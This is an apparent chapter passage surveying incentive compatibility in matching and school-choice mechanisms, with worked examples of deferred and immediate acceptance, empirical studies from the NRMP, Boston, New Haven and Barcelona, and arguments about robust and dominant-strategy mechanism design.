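| Ben, then Ana (honest) | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Ana, then Ben | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |
| Only Ben | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

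X does better on average by ranking honestly than by reversing the list, for any utilities that fit X's true ranking. But leaving Ana off the list gives X a better chance of getting Ben, so ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility fails. If an empty place is worth nothing to X, leaving Ana off is better on average when she is worth less than a third as much to X as Ben is, and honesty is better when she is worth more.

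Dipjyoti Majumdar's *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Stable Matching* shows that no stable procedure is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible if participants can submit any ranking, including one that leaves out partners they consider worse than being alone. If everyone regards being alone as the worst outcome, and so has to list every partner, deferred acceptance is truthful in this sense for participants with uniform beliefs, who consider all rankings by the others equally likely.

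Symmetry helps to explain the positive result. Under uniform beliefs, a hospital that swaps two names on its list swaps its chances of getting those two doctors. Its chance of getting a doctor depends only on the doctor's position on the list, and earlier positions have better chances, so it should list its true favourites first. Reordering the list can help in some markets, as it did when X moved Cleo above Ana, but under uniform beliefs such gains never outweigh the risk.

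### Markets with one stable matching

Economists have also looked for beliefs that make honest reporting a good strategy even when participants can shorten their lists. *Two-sided matching with incomplete information about others' preferences* (Roth, 1989) began the analysis of matching with incomplete information, using expected utility. According to Ehlers and Massó, the main results on dominant strategies carry over from the case where everyone knows all the rankings, but the results on equilibria do not.

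When everybody knows all the rankings and the proposers are honest, lies by the receiving side can change which matching results in equilibrium, but that matching is still stable under the true rankings. When participants don't know all the rankings, the outcome can be unstable. Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information*, describe an example of Roth's in which the possible markets have several stable matchings and no stable mechanism can produce a truly stable matching for every possible set of preferences.

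Ehlers and Massó found that in one-to-one matching, honest reporting is an ordinal Bayesian equilibrium of a stable mechanism if and only if every market that the participants think possible has a single stable matching. They assume strict rankings and a common prior, under which preferences may be correlated, and they let participants shorten their preference lists.

If some possible market has two stable matchings, the one chosen gives some participant a worse partner than the other would. If she cuts her list just below that better partner, she gets the better partner in this market, and she still gets someone at least as good in every other market where honesty would have given her one. Her chance of a partner that good therefore rises, so honesty is not best for every utility function consistent with her ranking. In the example with uniform beliefs, X's chance of getting Ben rises by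 1/8, the probability of a market in which both matchings are stable and X gets Ana if it is honest.

Conversely, suppose every possible market has exactly one stable matching. The outcome is then the same whichever side proposes. If a hospital could get a doctor by lying, it could also get that doctor by proposing and listing no one else. Honesty is dominant for proposers, so lying cannot get the hospital a better doctor than honesty does.

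The condition holds, for example, if all hospitals are known to rank doctors by the same exam grades. The top doctor gets her first choice, the next gets her favorite of the hospitals left, and so on, so there is only one stable matching whatever the doctors' preferences are. But the condition cannot hold if every combination of rankings is possible, however small the chance of a market with two stable matchings. The condition also isn't enough when hospitals have several places. Hospital X gained by hiding a place even though the market had only one stable matching, with or without the lie.

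### Why almost all priors give no escape

Uniform beliefs are a special case. Majumdar's paper shows that for all but a negligible set of priors, no procedure is both stable and ordinally Bayesian truthful, even if everyone must submit a complete list. The result cannot hold for markets with two participants on each side, because a hospital that must submit a complete list cannot gain by lying there.

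Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, found the same pattern for elections. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, dictatorship is the only voting rule without lotteries that makes honesty a dominant strategy if voters may have any ranking of three or more candidates and any candidate can win. Majumdar and Sen show that a large class of other rules is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible under uniform beliefs, but that only dictatorship is under generic independent priors.

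To see why, suppose two types of voter have the same two favourite candidates but rank them in opposite order. Each type could imitate the other, so both reports must give the same chance that one of the two favourites wins. Under uniform beliefs, many different sets of other voters' reports have equal probability, so the favourites can win in different cases under each report and still have the same overall chance. Under a generic prior, different sets almost never have equal probability, so one of the favourites must win in exactly the same cases under both reports. This is close to requiring that honesty be a dominant strategy. In *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, Mishra (2014) proves that, with independent generic beliefs and a mild extra condition, every voting rule without lotteries that is ordinally Bayesian truthful makes honesty a dominant strategy.

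The result weakens when rules can use lotteries. *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* shows that, with two voters and some generic priors, there are rules that treat the voters alike, never choose an outcome that both would want to replace, and do more than pick a dictator at random. This advantage can disappear if the designer isn't sure of the prior. Dasgupta and Mishra (2022), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, study lotteries that assign objects to people and require honesty to be best for all independent and identical priors close to a given one. With a mild extra condition, honesty must then be a dominant strategy.

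When payments are allowed, a designer who requires only Bayesian incentive compatibility can balance the budget exactly by spreading each trader's average payment over the possible cases. In matching without payments, she gains little from this weaker standard unless she knows a good deal about participants' beliefs.

### What the designer gives up

Letting the doctors propose makes honesty a dominant strategy for them and produces a stable matching, but it gives the hospitals their worst stable partners. Which side proposes does not affect who finds a partner, because the same participants are matched in every stable matching.

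How much the hospitals lose depends on the market. Suppose 1,000 doctors apply to 1,000 hospitals with one place each, and everyone ranks the whole other side at random. Each application goes to an almost random hospital, and the procedure stops when every hospital has had at least one. That takes about 7,500 applications, so doctors get roughly their seventh or eighth choice on average. Each hospital chooses from only seven or eight applicants on average, and the best of them is on average about 135th on its list. If the hospitals proposed, the two sides' average ranks would be swapped. Hospitals have strong reasons to shorten their lists, but a hospital that shortens its list too much ends up with nobody.

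An unstable mechanism has other drawbacks. Before the 1950s, American hospital hiring had no central clearinghouse, and hospitals and students signed contracts up to two years before graduation, when neither side knew how good the student would turn out to be. British regions later tried different matching procedures, which Alvin Roth compared in 1991. Manea's summary lists six unstable procedures, four of which had been abandoned, and two stable ones, both of which were still in use. The comparison is small, and two unstable procedures, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, survived. But Ehlers and Massó cite a later count of about 100 markets and submarkets with stable mechanisms, only three of which had dropped them after several years.

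### Small gains in large markets

Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, measured the incentive to lie in the National Resident Matching Program, which fills about 20,000 jobs a year. In the mid-1990s, students suspected that its algorithm favoured hospitals and that applicants could do better by gaming it. Roth and Peranson designed a version in which applicants propose, and the programme first used it in 1998.

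To find out how many applicants could gain by shortening their lists, they removed from every applicant's list the job he or she had received and all jobs ranked below it, then ran the match again. They restored the lists of applicants who had not gained and repeated the process with the rest until there were no more lists to restore. The number of applicants left is an upper limit on how many could gain, since some may have gained only because other applicants' lists were shortened. They ran the same test on hospital programmes.

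| Year | Applicants, old algorithm | Applicants, applicant-proposing | Programmes, old algorithm | Programmes, applicant-proposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 16 | 2 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

As the theory predicts, applicants have less to gain by lying when they propose, and programmes have more. Under either algorithm, at most about one applicant in a thousand could have gained. A closer check of the 1995 match lowered the upper limit on the number of programmes that could have gained from 23 to 12 when programmes propose, and from 36 to 22 when applicants do. Fewer than 1 percent of programmes could have gained by reporting fewer places than they had. Applicants don't have a dominant strategy even in the new version, because couples look for two jobs together and some jobs depend on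 others.

Roth and Peranson attribute the small numbers to short lists. Applicants can attend only a few interviews and rank only the hospitals they have visited. If lists stay short while the market grows, the set of stable matchings shrinks, even when preferences are unrelated. Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian (2005) proved that in one-to-one markets where one side draws random lists of a fixed length, the share of participants on the other side with more than one stable partner tends to zero as the market grows. Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak (2009) extended the result to employers with several places, showing that the share who could gain by misreporting their rankings or number of places also tends to zero if the others are honest.

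Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno (2017) showed that a slight imbalance between the two sides also leaves most participants with only one stable partner, even when lists are complete and random. With 1,001 doctors and 1,000 hospitals, doctors keep applying until one of them has been rejected by every hospital. Whichever side proposes, hospitals get about their seventh choice on average and doctors get a choice well past their hundredth. The earlier calculation assumed equal numbers on both sides, so it exaggerates how much the proposing side matters.

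Roth and Peranson computed their figures by treating the submitted lists as true preferences. If X in the two-by-two market has already lied by listing only Ben, the submitted lists have a single stable matching and nobody appears to have anything to gain from lying. Fernandez and colleagues make this objection, though short honest lists would also produce the small numbers that Roth and Peranson found.

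They also show that honesty may not be the only equilibrium even when every possible market has only one stable matching. In their example, three firms propose to three workers, and the workers are unsure only how one firm ranks two of them. In one equilibrium, two workers leave an acceptable firm off their lists. The workers' average utilities rise from 2, 2 and 1 under honesty to 3, 5 and 3, and the outcome is unstable. Adding a vanishingly small share of such participants to a large market can change the outcome for a large share of the others. But the workers in the example must expect each other to leave out the same firm, which is much harder to arrange among thousands of strangers.

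## Assigning school places

In many cities, families rank state schools and the district assigns the places. Schools usually do not choose their pupils, unlike the hospitals in the last section. The district gives each child a priority at each school, often for living nearby or having a sibling there, and a lottery decides between children with equal priority. Only families submit rankings, so deferred acceptance with students proposing makes honesty a dominant strategy for everyone who reports preferences. Its drawback is that it uses the order of a family's preferences but not their strength. A rule that responds to strength can serve families better, but it gives them a reason to rank strategically.

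### Immediate acceptance

The main alternative is the immediate acceptance rule, also called the Boston mechanism because Boston used it until 2005. Each student applies to her first choice, and the schools permanently fill their places from these applicants. Students without a place then apply to their second choices, which may already be full, and so on. A student rejected by a popular school may therefore lose a place at her second choice to students who ranked it first, even if she had a higher priority there. Under deferred acceptance she would risk nothing by applying to the popular school first, because acceptances are provisional until the end.

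Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, give an example with three students and three schools with one place each. The schools have no priorities, and the students agree on the order of the schools but not on how much the order matters:

| | Oak | Elm | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan's and Eve's utility | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Finn's utility | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

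Under deferred acceptance, everyone ranks honestly and the lottery decides. Each student has a 1/3 chance of each school, so each has an expected value of 1/3. Under immediate acceptance, Dan and Eve still rank honestly, but Finn puts Elm first and gets it for certain, which is worth 0.4 to him. Dan and Eve each have an even chance of Oak, so each also has an expected value of 0.4. In effect, Finn trades his chance of Oak, which the others value more than he does, for a certain place at Elm, without using money.

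Putting Elm first helps Finn only if he predicts the others' rankings correctly. If one of them also puts Elm first, he gets 0.2, whereas an honest ranking would give him 0.3. If he thinks each of the others will independently put Elm first with probability p, he should do so himself only if p is below 20 percent.

### When everyone gains from strategic ranking

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda generalise the example. They assume that all students rank the schools in the same order, that schools have no priorities and break ties by a fair lottery, and that there are enough places for everyone. Each student knows her own utilities and the distribution from which the others draw theirs. In any equilibrium where students with the same utilities use the same strategy, every student's expected utility is at least as high under immediate acceptance as under deferred acceptance, whatever her utilities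 are.

The proof gives each student a strategy that is as good for her as deferred acceptance. Suppose a student draws a type at random from the prior and submits the list that this type would submit in equilibrium. A popular school with q places fills them all whatever the lists look like, so with n students the average chance of getting in is q/n. By imitating a random type, the student gets this chance at every popular school, as she would under deferred acceptance. Her equilibrium list must be at least as good for her, because otherwise she would switch.

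Families' rankings of schools are similar in practice, though not identical as assumed. In 2007–2008, only 8 of Boston's 26 schools for ninth-graders had more first-choice applicants than places. If families' preferences had been unrelated, about 22 would have. When rankings are this similar, the usual tests of efficiency do little to distinguish between assignments. If everyone has the same ranking, any assignment that fills the better schools passes these tests, because no student can move to a better school without pushing another into a worse one.

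A strategy-proof rule cannot achieve the gains in the example. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that a rule that treats students symmetrically cannot in general be strategy-proof and also make all the trades of admission chances that would benefit everyone.

### Priorities and families who do not strategise

The theorem fails for some students once schools have priorities. *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* (Troyan, 2012) gives an example with three students and three schools, A, B and C, which have one place each. All three students rank the schools in that order. The first student has priority at B, and her utility is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. Under immediate acceptance she loses her priority unless she ranks B first, so in equilibrium she does so and gets 0.9. Under deferred acceptance she can rank A first and still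 be sure of B if A rejects her, which gives her an expected utility of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9, or about 0.93.

Troyan shows that such cases can arise whenever some student has a guaranteed place at one school but not at another, as children with neighbourhood priority often do. Immediate acceptance regains its advantage if welfare is judged ex ante, before students know their utilities or priorities. If everyone ranks the schools alike, each student's expected utility is at least as high under immediate acceptance as under any strategy-proof rule that treats students anonymously. This standard may suit a district choosing a rule for many years, but a family that already knows its address has less reason to accept it.

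Immediate acceptance can also weaken the advantage of living near a good school. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues describe six students in three neighbourhoods, one of whom has priority at the best school and so takes one of its two places. A student from the neighbourhood with the worst school has a 1/5 chance of the other place under deferred acceptance. Her chance rises to 1/4 under immediate acceptance, because another student applies to his local school instead of the best one to secure a place. Only one of the six is worse off under immediate acceptance, a student who lives near the best school but has no priority there.

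The theorem also assumes that all families strategise well. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) study a mixture of sophisticated families, who submit the lists that serve them best, and sincere families, who rank schools honestly. They assume that schools have strict priorities and that the sophisticated families know everyone's preferences and priorities. In equilibrium, a sincere student loses her priority to sophisticated students at every school except her first choice. In one of their examples, a sincere student has the highest priority at her second choice and would get a place there under deferred acceptance. Under immediate acceptance, a sophisticated student takes that place by ranking the school first, and the sincere student ends up at her last choice. Pathak and Sönmez report that nearly 20 percent of Boston's students listed two oversubscribed schools as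 their first and second choices, and that 27 percent of these students ended up without a place.

Lotteries make it harder to exploit sincere families. Suppose the three schools in the first example have two places each, and there are two students of each type, one sincere and one sophisticated. Only the sophisticated student with Finn's utilities ranks Elm first. The other five compete for Oak's two places, so each has a 40 percent chance of getting one, up from 33 percent under deferred acceptance. The sincere students with Dan's and Eve's utilities gain, expecting 0.36 instead of 0.33. The sincere student with Finn's utilities expects only 0.32, though he could have had Elm for certain by ranking it first.

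So a sincere student can gain or lose, depending on her preferences and on what the sophisticated students know. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2018), in *Playing on a Level Field*, find the same ambiguity in large markets with coarse priorities, where many students of each type prefer one rule and many prefer the other.

### Making honesty an equilibrium

Immediate acceptance does not always reward strategic lists. Suppose three students compete for one place at an art school and one at a science school. Each student is equally likely to be an artist or a scientist, prefers the matching school, and would rather have the other school than none. A single lottery orders the students. If everyone is honest, a scientist has these chances:

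| | Science school | Art school | No place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 6/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 |
| Immediate acceptance | 7/12 | 1/12 | 4/12 |

Deferred and immediate acceptance give different outcomes when two students of one kind come ahead of one student of the other kind in the lottery. If two artists come first and a scientist last, deferred acceptance gives the science school to the second artist, while immediate acceptance gives it to the scientist. Under immediate acceptance, a scientist who claimed to be an artist would swap her chances of the two schools, so honesty is best whatever her utilities. Honesty is therefore an ordinal Bayesian equilibrium, in the sense of the last section, and its outcome is better for everyone than that of deferred acceptance.

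Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, use this example to show that the designer has to know what share of students are scientists. If 60 percent are, honesty is no longer an equilibrium of immediate acceptance, because a scientist who is almost indifferent between the schools does better by claiming to be an artist. The designer can make honesty an equilibrium again by starting from deferred acceptance and sometimes moving the place to the last student. She moves it every time that student is a scientist behind two artists, but only two-thirds of the time when that student is an artist behind two scientists, a fraction she calculates from the 60 percent.

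They also tested both rules in the laboratory, with seven sessions using immediate acceptance and four using deferred acceptance. In each session, five Stanford undergraduates played 15 rounds in each of two markets.

In the first market, all students ranked the schools Gold, Silver and Bronze, with payoffs of 100, 67 and 25 points. Gold had two places and the others one each. Three students had priority everywhere. In equilibrium under immediate acceptance, the students with priority rank Gold first and Bronze second, because the other two students put Silver first. All five students did not play this equilibrium together in any round of the seven sessions. The two students without priority quickly learned not to put Gold first. But in the last five rounds, the students with priority submitted honest lists 66 percent of the time and the equilibrium list only 27 percent of the time. As a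 result, they went without a place 17 percent of the time, which would never happen in equilibrium.

In the second market, five students competed for four places, and every ranking was equally likely. Honesty was then an equilibrium under both rules. Students submitted honest lists 58 percent of the time under immediate acceptance and 66 percent under deferred acceptance, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If all students were honest, 61 percent would get their first choice under immediate acceptance. Under deferred acceptance, 33 percent would get it with a separate lottery at each school, and 50 percent with one lottery for all schools. The lists students actually submitted also gave significantly more of them their true first choice under immediate acceptance than under the version of deferred acceptance used in the experiment.

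The experiment therefore supports Bayesian mechanisms that make honest reporting an equilibrium, but not those that rely on families working out how best to misreport their preferences. It was a small test with symmetric preferences, and a real district would have to estimate the distribution of preferences before it could adjust its rule.

### Estimates from three cities

Economists have also estimated preferences from the lists families submitted and simulated other assignment rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, 83 percent of students got the school they ranked first, but *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) estimates that only 72 percent got their true first choice. The rest of the 83 percent had avoided competitive schools. For Barcelona, *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* (Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, 2018) estimates both families' preferences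 and how many families strategise.

Neither study measured what families believed about their chances of admission. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020) did so by surveying 417 households in New Haven, Connecticut, which assigned high-school places by a rule close to immediate acceptance. The families' estimates of their chances were wrong by 37 percentage points on average, and they underestimated how much ranking a school lower would hurt them. About a third put a school other than their favourite first. Whether they did so depended on what they believed their chances were and, given those beliefs, their true chances had no further effect.

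| City | Assumption about families | Average effect of switching to deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | They choose the best lists | Loss equivalent to 0.08 miles of travel |
| Barcelona | Some strategise and others do not | Loss of €1,020 |
| New Haven | They have accurate beliefs | Loss equivalent to 1.8 miles per trip |
| New Haven | They have the beliefs found in the survey | Gain equivalent to 3.9 miles per trip |

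The two rows for New Haven show how much the answer depends on the assumption about beliefs. With measured beliefs, the gain from switching to deferred acceptance is 27 percent of the benefit families get from the choice system over attending their neighbourhood school. Poorer families gain more than others. The comparison assumes that families are honest under deferred acceptance, but Kapor and colleagues find that the result holds under many kinds of departure from honesty. In Cambridge too, the small advantage of immediate acceptance shrinks if beliefs are biased and becomes a disadvantage if students rank honestly.

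If every family had accurate beliefs, immediate acceptance would do slightly better than deferred acceptance, by 0.55 miles per trip. But correcting the beliefs would be worth 4.5 miles, about eight times as much as the chance to express strong preferences. Using the information the district already provided did not make families' beliefs more accurate.

Calsamiglia and colleagues estimate that switching to deferred acceptance in Barcelona would create more losers than winners, while switching to top trading cycles would raise average welfare by €460. Both mechanisms are strategy-proof, but top trading cycles lets students trade the places at which they have priority, so a student may lose a place to someone with lower priority. Part of the loss under deferred acceptance in Barcelona therefore comes from respecting priorities rather than from making honesty a dominant strategy.

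### Students who could move up

Deferred acceptance can also give students places they would gain by swapping. Suppose Ida ranks three one-place schools in the order B, A, C, while Jon and Kay both rank them A, B, C. School A has no priorities, and its lottery ranks Ida first, Kay second and Jon third. School B gives priority to Jon, then Ida, then Kay.

1. Ida applies to B, and Jon and Kay apply to A. A keeps Kay and rejects Jon.
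2. Jon applies to B, which accepts him and rejects Ida.
3. Ida applies to A, which accepts her and rejects Kay.
4. Kay applies to B, which rejects her, and then gets a place at C.

Ida is now at A and Jon is at B, and each prefers the other's place. Swapping them would violate no priority, because only the lottery ranked Kay above Jon at A. But a district that always made such swaps would reward lying. Suppose Ida really ranks the schools B, C, A. Deferred acceptance then gives her C, Jon B and Kay A, and nobody can move up without harming someone else. If Ida instead claims to rank A second, deferred acceptance gives her A, and the swap then gives her B.

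Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, prove that no strategy-proof rule can make some students better off than deferred acceptance does without ever making anyone worse off, however the district breaks ties. Suppose a rule improves on deferred acceptance and moves a student up to school s. If s were the only school on her list, deferred acceptance would leave her without a place, because otherwise she could have gained by shortening her list. A rule that improves on deferred acceptance always places the same students, so it must leave her without a place too. A student who really wants only s can therefore gain by submitting the longer list.

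To measure the welfare lost by using a strategy-proof match, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) reran New York City's 2006–2007 high-school match with 250 different lotteries. On average, about 1,490 students, or 1.9 percent, could have moved to a school they preferred without hurting anyone or violating a priority. Another 4,300, or 5.5 percent, could have moved up if the district had ignored priorities, but about 34,900 students would then have missed out on a school they preferred while it admitted someone with a lower priority or ranking. In Boston, the corresponding gains were negligible. These calculations assume that families listed schools honestly, and families might submit different lists if the district made these swaps.

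The choice of lottery affected the number of first choices more than the first group of swaps did. Using one lottery for all schools gave 32,105 students their first choice, compared with 29,850 with a separate lottery at each school, and both versions are strategy-proof. Replacing New York's older, uncoordinated system also mattered. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, estimate that the new system achieves 80 percent of the possible gains over sending every child to a neighbourhood school.

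Onur Kesten's efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (2010) identifies applications that don't help the applicant but harm others. In the example, Kay's application to A takes Jon's place there, and she later loses the place anyway. If the procedure deletes A from her list and runs again, Ida gets B, Jon gets A and Kay still gets C. If Kay ranked above Jon at A because of a real priority rather than a lottery, the district would first ask for her consent. The theorem implies that this rule cannot be strategy-proof.

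Kesten's rule may also help fewer students than it could. In *Improvable Students in School Choice*, Knipe and Ortega (2025) study the students who gain in every improvement over deferred acceptance that helps as many students as possible. They show that Kesten's rule may help only two of these students when all but one of the students in the market could gain. Their own rule maximises the number of students who move up, and it sometimes violates fewer priorities than Kesten's. Because it also improves on deferred acceptance, some students must have a reason to lie under it too.

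### Random priority and probabilistic serial

When schools give no student priority over another, the simplest strategy-proof way to assign places is random priority, in which a lottery orders the students and each in turn takes a place at their favourite school that still has one. In 2001 Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin compared it with the probabilistic serial rule. Under this rule, all students accumulate probability of a place at their favourite school at the same rate. When a school's places are fully allocated, its students move on to their favourite among the schools that remain. The process ends when each student's probabilities add up to one, and these become their chances of a place at each school.

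Suppose two people rank four rooms A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, D, C. The first two people have these chances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The other pair's chances are the same with A and B swapped. Under random priority, someone who prefers A has a 1/12 chance of getting B, and someone who prefers B has a 1/12 chance of getting A. Both would gain by exchanging these chances, whatever their utilities. Probabilistic serial leaves no such exchange to make, so everyone in the example prefers it to random priority.

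But probabilistic serial can reward lying. Suppose three people compete for three rooms. The first two rank them A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, C, A. If everyone is honest, the first person gets A with probability 1/2, B with 1/6 and C with 1/3. If she claims to prefer B to A, she gets A with probability 1/4, B with 1/2 and C with 1/4. If A is worth 1 to her, B 0.9 and C nothing, the lie raises her expected utility from 0.65 to 0.70. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, with four or more people, no strategy-proof rule can both treat people with the same ranking equally and always leave no further exchange that everyone would accept.

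Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima showed that the chances under the two rules converge as the number of rooms of each kind grows, if the number of kinds stays fixed. In the four-room example, people who prefer A end up in B under random priority only when the lottery favours one group early on, so that one kind of room runs out before the other. With 100 rooms of each kind and 400 people, such imbalances are small relative to the market, and the chance of ending up in B falls from 1/12 to about 1 percent.

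Results about large markets also depend on the measure of welfare. *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) uses a score that falls evenly from 1 for a first choice to 0 for a last choice. It finds that, if every ranking is equally likely, two versions of immediate acceptance and a rule in which people choose in turn all achieve the highest possible average score in the limit. But with a thousand options, a fifth choice scores 0.996, almost the same as a first choice, though a family would notice the difference.

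### Strategy-proof in the large

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a condition between dominant strategies and Bayesian truthfulness. A rule is strategy-proof in the large if the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks to zero as the market grows, provided the others' reports are independent draws from the same distribution and every possible report has some chance of occurring. The condition must hold for every such distribution, so participants do not need to know which one is correct. A rule can meet the condition even if lying helps in a small market or against a particular set of reports.

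Probabilistic serial meets this condition. In a large market, one person's lie barely changes when each kind of room runs out, so she does best by always eating from her favourite kind that remains. In the three-person example, the lie worked because the first person could eat B and still find some of A left. With 100 rooms and 100 people of each type, A would run out after half the time whatever she did, and by delaying she would lose almost her whole share of it.

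Immediate acceptance does not meet the condition. If the example had a thousand students like each of Dan, Eve and Finn, and a thousand places at each school, a student like Finn would still gain by ranking Elm first when everyone else ranks the schools honestly. He would get 0.4 instead of 1/3, however large the market is.

Azevedo and Budish also showed that, under some regularity conditions, a designer can turn a Bayesian equilibrium of a rule like immediate acceptance into a mechanism that is strategy-proof in the large, with nearly the same outcomes in a large market. Families would report how much they value each school. The mechanism would estimate the distribution of preferences from all the reports and submit each family's equilibrium list for them. One family among thousands can hardly affect the estimate. The mechanism resembles the coordinator in the revelation principle, except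 that it estimates the prior from the reports.

In New Haven, a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism would spare families from guessing their chances of admission, which they did badly. They would instead have to put numbers on how much they prefer one school to another, and the district would have to calculate an equilibrium for them.

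## Beliefs and behaviour under each kind of mechanism

Families in New Haven lost more by misjudging their chances of admission than they could have gained from a rule that responds to strong preferences. Such misjudgments are harmless when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. But the designer may still need an accurate prior to write good rules, and people may still misreport because they do not realise that truthful reporting is best.

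### What traders and designers must know

The table shows who needs information about the others under some of the mechanisms described so far.

| Mechanism | What participants must know, besides their own types | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price | nothing | both priors, to choose a good price |
| Second best with threshold payments | nothing | both priors, to keep the broker solvent |
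| Buyer's offer with a reserve | the buyer must know the distribution of costs | the seller's prior, and preferably the buyer's |
| Split-the-difference double auction | the other side's distribution and strategy | nothing |
| McAfee's rule | nothing | nothing |
| Immediate acceptance | how other families are likely to rank schools | nothing |
| Deferred acceptance, students proposing | nothing | nothing |

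With one buyer and one seller, traders with dominant strategies do not need a prior, but the designer then needs one to set the price. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and everyone believes the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1]. A seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer asks 1/2, which achieves 75 percent of the first-best gains from trade if the prior is right. If values actually lie between 0 and 1/2, the buyer refuses. A designer who used the same prior to post a price of 1/2 would also get no trade, even though both traders have a dominant strategy.

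The designer could hedge by drawing the price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. This yields a third of the first-best gains if values are uniform on [0, 1/2], and 67 percent instead of 75 if the original prior is right. A posted price stays wrong until the designer notices, but a seller who makes the offer can learn from refusals. After a few, he may realise that values are lower than he thought and ask 1/4, which brings the gains back to 75 percent.

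Dobzinski and Shaulker point out a related advantage of offers. When the buyer makes one, the two traders don't have to agree about either distribution.

### The argument for dominant strategies

In 1987 Robert Wilson criticised game theory for assuming that traders know how likely the others are to have each type. He hoped for a "successive reduction in the base of common knowledge" needed for useful analysis. In *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2004) report that economists mostly responded by insisting on dominant strategies or ex post incentive compatibility, and they ask whether that response makes sense.

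The argument begins with the premise that the designer does not know what traders believe. She may have records of past sales that show how values are distributed, but nobody observes beliefs. This problem is hard to see in the usual models, where everyone is assumed to know everyone else's beliefs if values are independent, and a trader's value usually reveals his beliefs if values are correlated.

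A designer who doesn't know what traders believe may want a rule that works whatever they believe. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) showed that with private values this often amounts to requiring dominant strategies. If a buyer is certain that the seller's cost is 0.5, honesty must be her best choice against that cost. Since she could be certain of any other cost instead, honesty must be best against every possible cost.

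The equivalence holds if the designer wants one particular outcome for each set of types. It can fail if she would accept any of several outcomes, as in some problems with exact budget balance. For example, a designer who wants every worthwhile trade to happen and all the money to stay with the traders may not care how they divide the gains, so she could let the payments depend on the beliefs they report.

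Chung and Ely take the same point further. A designer can ask traders about what she doesn't know, so the less she is willing to assume, the more she should ask. Caution therefore seems to lead to more complicated mechanisms, in which traders would report their beliefs, their beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on.

Chung and Ely's defence of dominant strategies assumes an auctioneer who trusts her estimate of the distribution of bidders' values but wants to protect herself whatever the bidders believe. A dominant-strategy auction earns her the same expected revenue under all beliefs, while an auction that uses the bidders' beliefs may earn more under some and less under others. Chung and Ely prove that, if the distribution of values meets a regularity condition, no auction has a better worst case than the best dominant-strategy auction. With two bidders who each have two possible values,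 the condition holds if each bidder's low value is below the other's high value.

Chung and Ely also find a single set of beliefs under which no other auction does better than the best dominant-strategy auction. An auctioneer who expected bidders to hold those beliefs would therefore choose dominant strategies even if she cared only about average revenue. Outside the regular case, they give an example in which no expectation about bidders' beliefs would justify that choice. Yamashita and Zhu (2018), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, extend the positive results to some auctions in which one bidder's information affects another's value.

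One objection to choosing a mechanism for its best worst case is that another may do at least as well under all beliefs and better under some. In *Information Games and Robust Trading Mechanisms*, Carroll (2019) attributes this point to Tilman Börgers. Suppose two bidders disagree about whether a third will bid more than $10. The auctioneer can run her usual auction, let the two bet on the third's bid and charge a small fee. She earns more if they bet and loses nothing if they don't. In *Undominated Mechanisms*, Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) propose ruling out every mechanism that another beats in this sense, as an alternative to comparing worst cases.

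The objection is weaker for welfare than for revenue. A bet only moves money, so it adds nothing to the gains from trade, even though both bidders expect to profit from it. Likewise, Chung and Ely's theorem is about an auctioneer's revenue and does not show that dominant strategies protect gains from trade.

### When traders can spend money on information

Carroll studies welfare in bilateral trade when traders may, before they meet, spend money to learn about each other, hide what they know, disclose evidence or send costly signals. He subtracts these costs from the gains from trade and compares what each mechanism guarantees in the worst such situation. With dominant strategies, no trader has a reason to spend anything, because information about the other trader would not change the best report.

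Carroll cites evidence from Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez that Boston parents gathered information about other families' choices. One stated reason England moved away from the Boston mechanism was that it made parents play an "admissions game."

In Carroll's model each trader has two possible types, as in Myerson's example, where the good is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. If nobody could influence information, some Bayesian mechanism would always yield higher expected gains than the best dominant-strategy mechanism. When traders can influence it, the best guarantee comes from either a dominant-strategy mechanism or a flexible price, under which the seller asks either $20 or $80 and the buyer accepts or refuses.

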